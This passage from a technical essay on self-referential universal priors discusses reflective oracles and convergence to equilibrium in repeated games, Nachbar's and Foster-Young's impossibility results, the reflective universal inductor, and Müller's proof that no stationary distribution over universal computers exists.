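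Suppose, for example, that the only strategies are "always heads", with weight ½, and a fair coin, with weight ¼. Q's first output is heads with probability ½ + ⅛ = ⅝ and tails with probability ⅛, and Q gets stuck with probability ¼. Suppose that the oracle assigns this ¼ to tails, so that ζ gives heads ⅝ and tails ⅜. If the first move is heads, Q gives a second heads probability (9/16)/(5/8) = 9/10 and tails 1/10, leaving nothing for the oracle to assign. If the first move is tails, Q gives heads and tails probability (1/16)/(3/8) = 1/6 each, and the oracle has to assign the remaining ⅔.

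The completed predictions can thus differ a good deal from the mixture's. Rescaling the first-round probabilities would have left the odds on heads at five to one, but completion made them five to three. Dominance still holds, because every sequence gets at least a quarter of the probability that the fair coin gives it, however the oracle assigns the lost probability.

### What the players learn

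Suppose the players know which game they are in and can see all the moves, and each predicts every opponent with ζ and plays a best response. All the best responses belong to the class, so ζ dominates them and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. For every ε > 0, with probability one, there is a round after which play stays within ε, in their sense, of an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. This means that, with high probability, the chances of future moves are close to those in the equilibrium.

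This is an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, which may have many equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players could settle into cooperation or defection. They may also stay wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

Best responders in matching pennies end up randomising, although a best responder never needs to, since either move will do when both are equally good. If both players used deterministic strategies from the class, each would learn to predict the other almost perfectly. The first would then match nearly every time and the second would mismatch nearly every time, which is impossible. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to ties, as in the one-round game. If the players care very little about later rounds, they end up close to tossing a fair coin in each round.

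The theorem gives no time by which this happens, but dominance limits the total prediction error, as it does for Solomonoff's mixture. ζ's total loss exceeds that of any strategy πᵢ in the class by at most −log₂ wᵢ bits.

Suppose the opponent's strategy is deterministic and has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Someone who knew the strategy would lose nothing, so ζ loses at most 20 bits over the whole infinite game. Each round in which ζ gives the actual move a probability of ½ or less adds at least one bit to the loss, so there can be at most 20 such rounds. Similarly, ζ can give the actual move a probability of 0.9 or less in at most 131 rounds. If the opponent randomises, ζ loses at most 20 bits more than someone who knew the strategy. With several opponents, the total limit is the sum of the limits for each.

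The errors could still come late, and a best response to ζ in a complicated game may need a long program with a tiny weight. So the bound is reassuring for an infinite game, but we can infer rather little from it about the first hundred rounds.

### Nachbar's evil twins

A well-known theorem appears to rule out this construction. Nachbar (1997) proved that in many repeated games, players who optimise against suitably diverse priors each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003, journal version 2005) generalises the theorem to players who only approximately optimise and may randomise.

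The proof gives each deterministic strategy an "evil twin", an opposing strategy against which the original would be a bad choice for anyone who had learned to predict the twin. In matching pennies, the evil twin beats the original in every round. If winning pays 1 and losing costs 1, the original loses 1 per round, while tossing a coin would lose nothing on average. In games where each player wants to choose differently from the other, such as two people trying not to meet, a strategy can be its own evil twin.

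Suppose each player's prior covers a set of strategies, and each set contains an evil twin for every strategy in the other. If the players can learn to predict every strategy in both sets, none of those strategies can be a best response. The prisoner's dilemma is an exception because defecting is the better move in each round whatever the opponent does, so an impatient player can always defect without regret.

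To extend the argument to randomised strategies, Nachbar needs a condition that Wyeth and his coauthors call purity. The table lists the properties that, according to their summary of the theorem, no set can combine in games like matching pennies.

| Condition | Does the oracle class meet it? |
|---|---|
| Learnability: players learn to predict any opponent in the set | Yes, because ζ dominates every strategy in it |
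| Consistency: each player has a strategy in the set that is almost a best response | Yes, because exact best responses stay in it |
| Caution and symmetry: simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails, don't lead out of the set | Yes, because a program can make the change |
| Purity: every randomised strategy has a deterministic version in the set that makes only moves to which the original gives more than some fixed positive probability | No |

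Purity seems harmless, and Nachbar defended it on grounds of simplicity. A player who takes a randomised strategy seriously, he argued, should also consider a simpler version without the coin tosses. If the randomised strategy is a best response, so is the deterministic one, because a best responder randomises only between equally good moves. But the deterministic strategy has an evil twin, so it can't be a best response, and therefore neither can the randomised one.

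In the oracle class, a randomized strategy may have no deterministic version within the class. Let T₁, T₂, T₃, … be a list of all the oracle programs. In round t, strategy D asks the oracle whether Tₜ would play heads with probability above ½ after the current history, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If Tₜ is deterministic, the oracle's answer is certain and correct, so D never makes the move that Tₜ would make in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each sometimes makes a move to which D gives probability zero, and none can serve as D's deterministic version. An ordinary program couldn't carry out D, because it would have to run Tₜ, which might never finish.

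This is an exception to the theorem, but it leaves much of Nachbar's interpretation intact. Nachbar concluded that if players are to predict and optimise at once, their beliefs must contain something like an equilibrium before play begins. A reflective oracle provides that, because its answers about all the programs agree with each other before anyone has made a move.

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to require less learning. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) requires only that players be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the set, and shows that this is possible in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses Norman's result to argue that agents built on language models can reach equilibrium play. It assumes a grain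 of truth instead of constructing one, and it has to exclude a class of games with adversarial payoffs where the impossibility still holds. The oracle construction needs no such exclusion among computable repeated games.

### Payoffs that nobody else knows

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a similar conclusion without restricting the players' priors. Their players, A and B, play matching pennies for prizes such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips, and neither knows how much the other values each prize. These values are drawn at random from a continuous range, once, before play begins.

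If neither player randomises, at least one of them must be predicting badly, as in the ordinary game. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when two moves are exactly equal in value. Suppose B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. B is indifferent only if

0.127 × (buying a cone) + 0.873 × (eating chips) = 0.127 × (drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a shake),

where each prize stands for its value to B. The slightest change in one value breaks the tie. B's predictions depend only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far, and there are only countably many finite histories of moves. Each history produces a tie for a set of values that has probability zero, and countably many such sets together still have probability zero.

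This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, by showing that good prediction would force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires exact ties. If the range of uncertainty about the payoffs is small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles near equilibrium. An outside observer may still see heads and tails occur with the equilibrium frequencies, even though the players' own predictions fail.

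The oracle construction violates the assumption that payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, because it requires computable payoffs, and there are only countably many of those. Foster and Young's theorem allows exceptions with total probability zero, so every computable payoff could be an exception. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the necessary ties can arise because ζ includes programs that sometimes get stuck, and the oracle's completions of these programs change ζ's exact probabilities enough to make two moves equal in value.

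The escape is therefore narrow. The convergence theorem does not apply to Foster and Young's original game, because a number drawn from a continuous range is almost never computable. Foster and Young's own theorem is also narrow, because it requires perfect rationality. Their argument from exact ties does not cover a player who is willing to accept a tiny loss and so could randomise between nearly tied moves.

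### One oracle for everyone

The convergence theorem assumes that all players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and his coauthors concede that this is hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for partly cooperative groups, such as members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. ζ can learn even if the opponent uses no oracle, as long as the opponent's strategy belongs to the class, which includes all computable strategies.

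For any strategy, there is some reflective oracle with which a program can compute it. An opponent with a different reflective oracle from ζ's could therefore always play the move that ζ considers less likely, and ζ would never learn to predict it.

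## Can a universal prior be defined through its own predictions?

The predictor ζ belongs to its own hypothesis class, but this relies on an oracle that answers questions about every program that consults the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* had already suggested that such an oracle could support a version of Solomonoff induction for a predictor that is part of the environment it predicts. A more literal version of P = F(P) would use an oracle that answers questions only about the prior's own predictions.

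Meulemans and colleagues at Google built a prior of this kind, called the reflective universal inductor. They wanted its class of possible worlds to include every computable world and every world that combines a computable environment with agents that reason from the prior. They considered anything else in the class a drawback, because they wanted to go beyond the computable only as far as the agents require.

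### A mixture that programs can consult

AIXI treats the agent and its environment as two programs that exchange actions and observations. In the new construction, a hypothesis is a single program that prints the whole history, including the agent's own actions, as one string of bits. Programs can toss coins and consult an oracle. Write λᵢ(h) for the probability that the output of program i begins with the string h, and wᵢ for the program's weight. The mixture is

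ρ(h) = w₁λ₁(h) + w₂λ₂(h) + …

and its probability for the next bit b after the history h is ρ(b | h) = ρ(hb)/ρ(h).

A question to the oracle consists of a bit b, a fraction p and a history h. It asks whether ρ(b | h) is greater than p. The oracle has to meet two conditions for every question:

ρ(b | h) > p implies that the oracle answers 1 (yes) with certainty, and

ρ(b | h) < p implies that the oracle answers 0 (no) with certainty.

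When ρ(b | h) equals p, the oracle may randomise. These are the conditions for a reflective oracle, except that every question is now about ρ. The definition is circular because the oracle's answers about ρ must be correct, and ρ averages over programs whose outputs depend on the oracle.

A program can find any of ρ's predictions to any accuracy by asking questions that each halve the interval containing it. Ten questions locate it to within a thousandth. A program can therefore describe a world containing reasoners by looking up ρ's predictions whenever a reasoner needs to form an expectation, and that world is itself one of the hypotheses in ρ.

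### A contrarian with a quarter of the weight

Suppose the mixture contains only two programs. Program A has weight ¾ and outputs 1 with probability 0.6. Program B has weight ¼. It asks the oracle whether ρ gives the next bit a probability above ½ of being 1, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle says yes with probability q, B outputs 1 with probability 1 − q, and

ρ(1) = ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × (1 − q) = 0.45 + 0.25(1 − q).

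If the oracle always returned no, ρ(1) would be 0.7 and the correct answer would be yes. If it always returned yes, ρ(1) would be 0.45 and the correct answer would be no. The only solution is ρ(1) = 0.5, which requires 0.25(1 − q) = 0.05, so q = 0.8.

The contrarian program C queried a reflective oracle about its own output, and the oracle had to answer yes with probability 1/2. B queries the oracle about a forecast that also depends on A, which leans towards 1. To offset that lean, the oracle must answer yes with probability 4/5, and B outputs 1 with probability 1/5.

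Both programs can continue in the same way, with B asking the oracle a new question before each bit. If the first bit is 1, A's share of the weight rises to 0.9. B can then move the forecast only between 0.54 and 0.64, so the oracle answers yes with certainty and B outputs 0. If the first bit is 0, A's share falls to 0.6, the forecast is ½ again, and the oracle answers yes with probability 0.65.

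If B is producing the bits, its share of the weight approaches 1 and q approaches ½. Although B always outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, in the long run it behaves like a fair coin, and ρ correctly assigns probability ½ to each bit value.

### Why programs must limit their questions

Some programs cause a worse problem than B. Suppose we replace B with a program L, also with weight ¼, that repeats B's query until the oracle answers no, and then outputs 1. If the oracle has any chance of answering no, L eventually outputs 1 with probability one, so ρ(1) = 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7 and the oracle should always answer yes. But if the oracle always answers yes, L never outputs anything, so ρ(1) = 0.45 and the oracle should always answer no. Therefore, no oracle can be correct about this mixture.

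A reflective oracle can handle L because of completion, which assigns lost probability to definite outputs. The oracle always answers yes, so L runs forever, and completion treats L as if it had produced an output. If completion assigns at least 0.2 of L's lost probability to output 1, the completed mixture gives 1 a probability of at least 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, so "yes" is an acceptable answer. The reflective universal inductor counts only what programs really output, so it must exclude programs like L.

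Meulemans and colleagues exclude them by limiting how many questions each program can ask the oracle before it prints a bit. For each bit, the program first computes a number N without consulting the oracle, then continues computing with at most N questions, and then prints the bit. It may still run forever without printing the bit, because the rule doesn't limit computing time.

The limit is loose because N may depend on everything the program has done so far and on new coin tosses. For example, a program may toss a coin until it gets heads, and set N to 4ⁱ if heads first comes up on toss i. The average number of questions is then infinite, but the program still obeys the limit because it fixes N before asking any.

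This leaves enough room for a program that acts on ρ's predictions exactly. In Eisenstat's halving procedure, the program tosses a coin after each question to decide whether to stop. It can instead make all the tosses beforehand and use the number of tosses up to the first heads as N. It then outputs 1 with probability exactly ρ(1 | h) and otherwise outputs 0. (This gives 0 any probability that ρ loses to stuck programs.)

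### Why the inductor exists

The existence proof again uses a table of oracle answers, query(b, p, h), and a table of candidate probabilities, eval(b, h), this time for ρ(b | h). As before, the map Φ sends each pair of tables to a set of new pairs (query′, eval′) where the answers in query′ are correct according to the old eval. The new eval′(b, h) must equal the mixture's prediction when its programs get their oracle answers from the old query table.

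At a fixed point, eval lists the mixture's true predictions, and query answers questions about them correctly. The proof for reflective oracles needed a further argument that its eval table described what programs really do. This proof builds the requirement that eval be accurate into Φ, but then has to show that the true predictions vary continuously.

For query′, Kakutani's conditions hold for the same reasons as before. Each entry of eval′ has exactly one value, so we only need eval′ to be continuous, meaning that every prediction converges whenever every entry of the query table does.

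Each prediction is a ratio, ρ(hb)/ρ(h). Its denominator is never zero, because some program prints h without consulting the oracle. The weights add up to at most 1, so programs far down the list contribute very little to either sum, whatever the oracle answers. So it is enough to show that λᵢ(h) is continuous for each program separately.

A program with no limit on its questions can break this. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that asks a different question each time and prints h after the first yes. Consider a sequence of query tables in which the nth table gives a yes with probability c/n to each of the first n questions, and never to later ones. Every entry converges to zero, and with a table of zeros the program never prints h. Yet its probability of printing h with the nth table is

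1 − (1 − c/n)ⁿ,

which approaches 1 − e⁻ᶜ. The limit is about 63 per cent for c = 1 and 86 per cent for c = 2.

Fixing N in advance rules this out. For a single output bit, the program's possible runs form a tree that branches at coin tosses and oracle answers. The oracle has no influence before the first question, so we can ignore runs that take very long to reach that question and lose only a small probability ε, whichever oracle the program consults. This leaves finitely many points where a first question occurs, each with its own limit N.

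From each of these points, we can compare the program's oracle with one that answers every question by tossing a fair coin. The coin gives each answer with probability ½, and any other oracle gives it with probability at most 1, so a run that asks at most N questions is at most 2ᴺ times as likely with another oracle as with the coin. If the very long runs from a point have total probability below ε/2ᴺ with the coin, their total probability is therefore below ε with every oracle. Dividing ε among the finitely many points keeps the overall loss small.

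What remains involves only finitely many questions, so its probability is a polynomial in the corresponding entries of the query table and varies continuously. For longer strings, the same argument applies to each bit, and the small losses add up. The argument does not apply to program L, which has no N and therefore no factor of the form 2ᴺ to bound how much another oracle can change its behaviour.

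The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then gives a fixed point. The theorem covers every universal choice of weights that a program can approximate from below, including Solomonoff's. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether a given choice of weights determines a unique inductor.

### Learning a world that contains the predictor

ρ is the mixture itself, so it dominates every program in the class without any further construction. The reflective-oracle version needed the self-referential program Q to achieve dominance, because completing a mixture changes its predictions.

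The convergence theorem follows. If some program in the class generates the history, then with probability one, the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and this program give to any future event shrinks to zero, even counting events that depend on the whole infinite future. This holds even if the world contains any number of reasoners who consult ρ and act on what they learn, including contrarians like B, as long as the world's program respects the limit on questions.

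A predictor whose hypotheses can use its own forecasts also avoids one failure of ordinary Solomonoff induction. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) constructs a sequence of bit pairs like Wyeth and Hutter's, in which the second bit always copies the first. The construction uses the universal mixture's own predictions to choose the first bits, so that the mixture never settles on predicting the copies. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a universal predictor built on a reflective oracle does learn such copying rules.

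The proof uses a hypothesis under which the second bit of each pair copies the first and every other bit has the probabilities the predictor itself assigns. A reflective predictor can include this hypothesis, but an ordinary universal mixture cannot, because the mixture's forecasts are not computable. The hypothesis and the predictor give the same forecast for the first bit of every pair, so any difference in their total loss comes from the copied bits. If the hypothesis has weight 2⁻²⁰, dominance limits the predictor's total loss on the copied bits to 20 bits, however an adversary chooses the other bits.

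The same reasoning applies to the reflective universal inductor. The hypothesis is in the class because a program can copy one bit of each pair and use the halving procedure for the other, with the coin tosses made in advance.

Kusum extends the result to rules that give only a range, such as "after two 1s, the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8". The corresponding hypothesis uses the predictor's forecast if it lies in the range, and the nearest end of the range otherwise. If the true probabilities always respect the range, the distance between the predictor's forecasts and the range shrinks to zero with probability one. The rest of the process need not be computable, even with the oracle. This suits an embedded reasoner, which may understand a few regularities in its world without a full model of it.

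### One mixture or every program

The two kinds of oracle treat stuck programs differently. The earlier program outputs 1 with probability ½, outputs 0 with probability ¼, and otherwise gets stuck. If its weight is w, it contributes w/2 to ρ's probability for 1 and w/4 to its probability for 0, as in Solomonoff's original mixture. With a reflective oracle, it may contribute anything from w/2 to 3w/4 to the probability for 1, and the rest of w goes to 0. The oracle determines this split regardless of the program's simplicity.

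Meulemans and colleagues see this as the main conceptual drawback of reflective oracles, though they acknowledge that it does little harm to prediction, because the convergence theorem and the limit on total error still hold in worlds that never get stuck. Their alternative also requires an assumption. The probabilities that ρ gives to 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, and they propose assigning the remainder to a special symbol that means the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist. This treats an endless computation as the end of the world, but at least it does not distort the forecasts for the two real outcomes.

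The reflective oracle has the advantage when agents have different priors, because they can all share it. It answers questions about every program, including programs that compute mixtures with different weights. An inductor's oracle answers questions about only one mixture, so every agent that uses it must start from the same prior. The agents can still end up with different beliefs if they observe different things, but this is less general than Kalai and Lehrer's setting, where players could begin with quite different opinions of each other.

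It also limits planning. An agent with a reflective oracle can compare the values of two actions over the infinite future by asking a single question. An agent with an inductor's oracle has to calculate the values from ρ's predictions, and it can only approximate them because an exact value may require infinitely many predictions.

Suppose an agent has two actions and two possible observations, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent wants to know the value of an action to within 0.005, assuming it will later behave as ρ predicts. The method in the existence proof for such agents looks 57 steps ahead and allows for more than 10³⁶ questions. That is far too many to be practical, but the theory permits it because the agent can compute the limit in advance. Worlds containing agents that plan further ahead and more accurately over time also remain in the class. Meulemans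 and colleagues prove that groups of these agents converge to a form of approximate equilibrium that allows for links between an agent's own choices and those of others.

Kusum shows that an oracle that answers questions about a single predictor may or may not provide much less information than one that covers every program, depending on the predictor. Two predictors can give every finite sequence probabilities within a factor of two of each other, while the forecasts of one reveal information that nobody could compute from the other's. So a predictor can dominate a class of hypotheses without its forecasts being enough to reconstruct those hypotheses.

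Some universal predictors have this property. Kusum starts with the standard predictor built on a reflective oracle and changes its forecast after each history of some number of 1s followed by a single 0. There are infinitely many such histories, enough to match one with every pair of a hypothesis and a history. If the hypothesis gives probability p to a 1 after the history in its pair, the altered predictor gives probability ⅓ + p/3 to a 1 after the matching history. For example, 0.6 becomes 0.533, and anyone who sees 0.533 can recover 0.6.

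Any infinite sequence contains at most one of these places, just after its first 0. The altered predictor therefore assigns every finite sequence at least a third of the probability that the original assigned it, and learns almost as well. Its forecasts contain the whole class of hypotheses, but only in its predictions after histories that mostly never happen. It is an open question whether the standard predictor's forecasts also suffice.

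### The weights still come from outside

The fixed point determines ρ's predictions only after someone has chosen the weights. In the example with programs A and B, suppose B has weight v and A has weight 1 − v. If v is at least 1/6, the self-consistent forecast is ½. If v is smaller, B's weight is too small to lower the forecast to ½, and the forecast is 0.6(1 − v). With v = 0.1, ρ(1) = 0.54. Each choice of v gives a self-consistent prior, and the equation P = F(P) gives no reason to prefer one over another.

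Solomonoff's rule assigns weights to infinitely many programs without anyone choosing each weight by hand, but the weights depend on the choice of a universal machine. Program i gets weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest description of its code on that machine. Switching to another machine changes every length by at most a constant, and so every weight by at most a constant factor, but this constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines. A difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Meulemans and colleagues concede that they have replaced an arbitrary choice of prior with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding.

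Several encodings matter. One turns programs into strings of bits, which gives them lengths. Another specifies how programs write their oracle queries, so changing it can make the same program submit a different query. A third turns actions and observations into bits. Suppose the possible observations are red, green and blue, encoded as 0, 10 and 11. A program that tosses a fair coin for every bit then gives red a probability of ½ and the others ¼ each. If red and blue swap codes, the same program gives blue a probability of ½ and the others ¼ each.

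Some features of the prior don't depend on the choice of machine and encodings. A world with two copies of the same agent has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated agents of the same complexity, because the description has to specify the agent only once. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, for any such choice, the joint weight of some combinations of an agent and an environment exceeds the product of their separate weights by as large a factor as we like.

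Kusum finds a similar agreement between predictors. If two universal predictors dominate the same class, and the forecasts of each suffice to compute exactly that class, then description lengths based on their forecasts differ by at most a constant. Both results limit the encoding problem but do not solve it, because an early prediction can depend heavily on the constant. To remove the choice altogether, a condition would have to apply to the machines that define the weights as well as to the predictions.

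## Can a stationary distribution free the prior from its programming language?

The usual defence of a universal prior's dependence on its programming language is the invariance theorem. Let Kᵤ(s) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer U print the string s. For any other computer V, some string of bits works as an interpreter: if U reads it first, U then treats everything that follows exactly as V would. Write Kᵤ(V) for the length of the shortest interpreter. Then

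Kᵤ(s) ≤ Kᵤ(V) + Kᵥ(s),

because the interpreter followed by V's shortest program for s is itself a program for s on U. If V is universal too, the same holds with U and V exchanged. The two lengths therefore never differ by more than the longer of the two interpreters, whatever the string.

The theorem is reassuring for long strings. If the interpreters take 1,000 bits, two program lengths of around a billion bits agree to within one part in a million. But for a string of 500 bits, the theorem rules out almost nothing. Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two computers and then lengthen the sequence, their program lengths per bit converge, but if we fix the sequence first, the program lengths on two computers can differ by any amount.

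The disagreement carries over to predictions. Suppose "always 1" has a 10-bit program and "a thousand 1s, then only 0s" has a 30-bit program. A thousand 1s fit both hypotheses equally well, so the odds remain 2²⁰ to one, or about a million to one, in favour of another 1. If another computer swaps the two lengths, the odds are a million to one in favour of a 0. The next bit will rule out one of the hypotheses, but the theorem doesn't help a reasoner who has to bet on that bit.

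*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* mentions the usual reply, that different versions of Solomonoff's prior converge as data accumulate. When a computable process generates the data, they converge with probability one, because each converges to the truth. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of these priors there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Experience can't choose the language either. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) imagine creatures that each follow a fixed rule for answering 19 questions, with 19 possible answers to each. The creatures face one question a day, and a wrong answer kills them. If every possible rule is equally common at the start, those that survive three days have answered three questions correctly, but only one in 19 of them survives a new question, which is no better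 than chance. Selection can strengthen a bias only if the original population had one.

One response is to trust only the conclusions that hold no matter which computer defines the prior. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a theory, built on universal priors, that counts only these conclusions as predictions. One such prediction is that after enough 1s, the next bit is probably 1, but no particular number of 1s is enough on every computer.

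Another response is to allow only "natural" computers. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest calling a computer natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference computer. A computer with a long, arbitrary string wired into it would fail this test. They concede that there is no agreed reference computer, and that choosing the most natural computer as the reference would be circular.

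### Computers that turn into one another

A circular definition can still have a solution, and Markus Müller looked for one in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, a 2006 preprint published in a journal in 2010. The paper begins with a string s of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal computer fed random bits prints s with probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A "bad" computer prints s if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise behaves like the ordinary computer on the rest of the input. The bad computer is also universal, but it prints s with probability above ½.

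The definition of universality doesn't favour either computer. But the bad computer needs only one bit of input to emulate the ordinary one, whereas the ordinary computer needs about a million bits to emulate the bad one, because the interpreter has to contain s. Müller therefore proposed weighting computers by how often random input makes other computers emulate them.

Two machines are enough to show how this works. Suppose that in each step machine A turns into B with probability ¼, and B turns into A with probability ½. If A currently has weight a, its weight after one step is

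F(a) = ¾a + ½(1 − a) = ½ + ¼a.

The weights stay the same only if a = ½ + ¼a, which gives a = ⅔ for A and ⅓ for B. These weights are the stationary distribution, a fixed point of the process. The process approaches them from any starting point. If B has all the weight at first, for example, A's weight goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and so on towards ⅔. A ends up with more weight because B turns into A more easily than A turns into B.

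Müller applied the same idea to all universal computers. A computer here is any computable function from finite strings to finite strings, possibly with no output for some inputs. Computer C turns into D after reading x if, for every string y, C's output on x followed by y is the same as D's output on y. At each step, the process feeds the current computer one bit, chosen at random from those that turn it into a universal computer. At least one bit always does, and if both do, each has probability ½.

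A stationary distribution μ would satisfy

μ(U) = μ(V₁)P(V₁ → U) + μ(V₂)P(V₂ → U) + …

where the sum runs over all universal computers and P(V → U) is the probability that V turns into U in one step. The prior could then average the computers' own priors using the weights μ, and nobody would have to choose a language.

A stationary distribution would also be unique. Every universal computer can turn into every other, so standard results on such processes imply that there is either exactly one stationary distribution, with positive weight on every computer, or none. If there is none, the probability of being at any particular computer shrinks to zero over time.

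### The virus

Müller proved that there is none. The proof constructs a computer M₁ that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block consists entirely of 0s, M₁ behaves from then on like a fixed universal computer U. Otherwise it moves on to the next block. If the input ends before any block of 0s, M₁ prints a 1 for each block it has completed.

1. Let Mᵢ be what M₁ has turned into after i − 1 blocks without success. These computers are all different, because with no further input each prints a different number of 1s.
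2. They are all universal, because a block of i 0s turns Mᵢ into U.
3. Any other block of i bits turns Mᵢ into Mᵢ₊₁. This happens with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ.
4. The probability that the process moves along this sequence forever is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, which is about 0.289.

So a process that starts at M₁ has at least a 28 per cent chance of never returning to it. If there were a stationary distribution, the process would be certain to return to every computer. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it mostly turns into slightly modified copies of itself.

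With only finitely many computers this could not happen. The possible weightings would form a compact convex set, and one step of the process would be a continuous map from that set to itself, so Brouwer's theorem would guarantee a fixed point. With infinitely many computers, a sequence of distributions can converge to a limit that is not a distribution. For example, if we put all the weight on M₁, then all of it on M₂, and so on, the weight of each computer converges to zero. Allowing weights that add up to less than one would restore compactness, but then the only fixed point gives every computer a weight of zero.

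This problem does not arise in the existence proofs for reflective oracles, because each entry in their infinite tables only has to lie between 0 and 1. The weights on computers must also add up to 1, and a limit of such weights need not.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller's other proof suggests that the virus is more than a technicality that a better-designed process could avoid. We can rename every computer by applying a rule σ to its output, where σ is any computable rule that exchanges strings one for one, such as swapping all 0s and 1s. If C turns into D after reading a certain bit, the renamed C turns into the renamed D after reading the same bit. Renaming therefore leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged. Since there can be only one stationary distribution, each computer must have the same weight as its renamed version.

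The weights also give each string a probability, which is the total weight of the computers that print it without further input. A string must then be as probable as every string that some renaming turns it into. There are infinitely many of those, so each must have probability zero. But some universal computer prints the string, and a stationary distribution would give that computer positive weight, which is a contradiction.

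This argument hardly depends on how the process works. We could stop the virus by making the process leave computers that are bad at emulating others, but the contradiction would remain as long as the new process treated renamed computers alike and could reach any computer from any other.

Müller gives renaming a physical interpretation. To assign a complexity to the state of a gas, we first have to write the state as a string. We could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and we could use many different number formats. Any two such encodings differ by a computable renaming, and changing the encoding changes the complexities. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the computer must fail, because it will face this ambiguity.

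That goes further than the theorem, which covers only methods that treat all renamings alike. A method that treated them differently would need grounds for doing so. Swapping 0s and 1s seems harmless, while exchanging the string "0" with a million random bits produces something much like the bad computer, but calling the second renaming more complicated already assumes a language in which to describe it. The method could instead appeal to something outside the mathematics, such as which computers are easiest to build, but it would then rely on the kind of outside choice that Müller wanted to eliminate.

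### Computers with a reset word

Some restricted sets of computers do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, we choose a universal computer U and a reset word of at least two bits. They must be chosen so that U can emulate every computer using an interpreter that doesn't contain the reset word. We then modify every computer to behave like U on whatever follows the reset word, whenever that word appears in its input. The restricted set consists of the modified computers that can still emulate all the others.

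From any state, the next few bits may spell the reset word. For a ten-bit word the chance is at least 1/1024, so the modified version of U keeps at least that much weight in the long run. Probability can no longer escape, and the set has a unique stationary distribution even though it is infinite.

This removes some of the arbitrariness of picking one computer. If a set has a stationary distribution and contains, for each computer, another that prints the same outputs with 0s and 1s swapped, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability, although a single computer might strongly favour one of them. The weights are also somewhat related to ease of emulation. If k bits can turn C into D, then D has at least 2⁻ᵏ times C's weight. This guarantee is weak, since for the ordinary and bad computers it would ensure only that the ordinary one has at least half the weight of the bad one.

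In return, someone has to choose U and the reset word, and different choices give different weights. No set of computers is the natural one, either, because renaming the outputs of all the computers in a set that has a stationary distribution gives another set that has one, with the probabilities of the strings rearranged to match. Müller later accepted this dependence. *Law without law* (2017) fixes an arbitrary universal computer and relies on the agreement that the invariance theorem does guarantee.

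### Averages and vantage points

Another way to avoid choosing a computer is to average over all of them with weights chosen in advance, and let the evidence adjust the weights. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) shows that this changes little, because for any weights that a program can approximate from below, the average is itself Solomonoff's prior for some universal computer.

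The converse also holds, so the right weights can reproduce any version of Solomonoff's prior. Let ξ be the version we want, and let c be an average over all universal computers with any such weights. Since c is one of the hypotheses in ξ, we can split off a small share δ of it and write

ξ = (1 − δ)ξ′ + δc.

The remainder ξ′ is also a version of Solomonoff's prior, so the right-hand side is an average over universal computers with most of its weight on one of them. Such an average can therefore equal the bad computer's prior, and choosing the weights is no easier than choosing a computer.

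Young's averages are still useful for learning from a collection of separate strings that come from the same source. Dominance limits the total excess loss over the collection, so the average excess per string shrinks to zero as the collection grows.

Ebtekar and his coauthors instead give up the search for a neutral measure of simplicity. They equip a universal computer with a tape that holds everything the reasoner can already look up, such as the contents of its hard drive and the web. They call this combination the reasoner's vantage point. The shorter a program is from this vantage point, the more weight it gets. Someone who prefers another language only has to put an interpreter for it on the tape.

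They prove that a rival predictor can beat the resulting prior by at most the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's code but not on the tape, plus a constant that depends only on the computer. They also prove that no short program can create such information. The bad computer's prior would beat the ordinary one by about a million bits on the string s, but only someone who already had s could have built that computer. This seems the most useful of the later proposals, because it explains why a reasoner need not worry about most of the languages it could have used. However, the guarantee covers only logarithmic loss, not the number of wrong guesses.

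The constant still depends on the underlying computer. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that everyone settle on one as a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to converge on it without negotiating. That would provide the agreed reference computer that Rathmanner and Hutter lacked, although the choice now matters less. Different reasoners would still have different tapes, and therefore different priors. The reflective universal inductor requires all its agents to start from the same prior, so someone would have to choose one tape for all of them.

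## How many fixed points are there, and what could choose between them?

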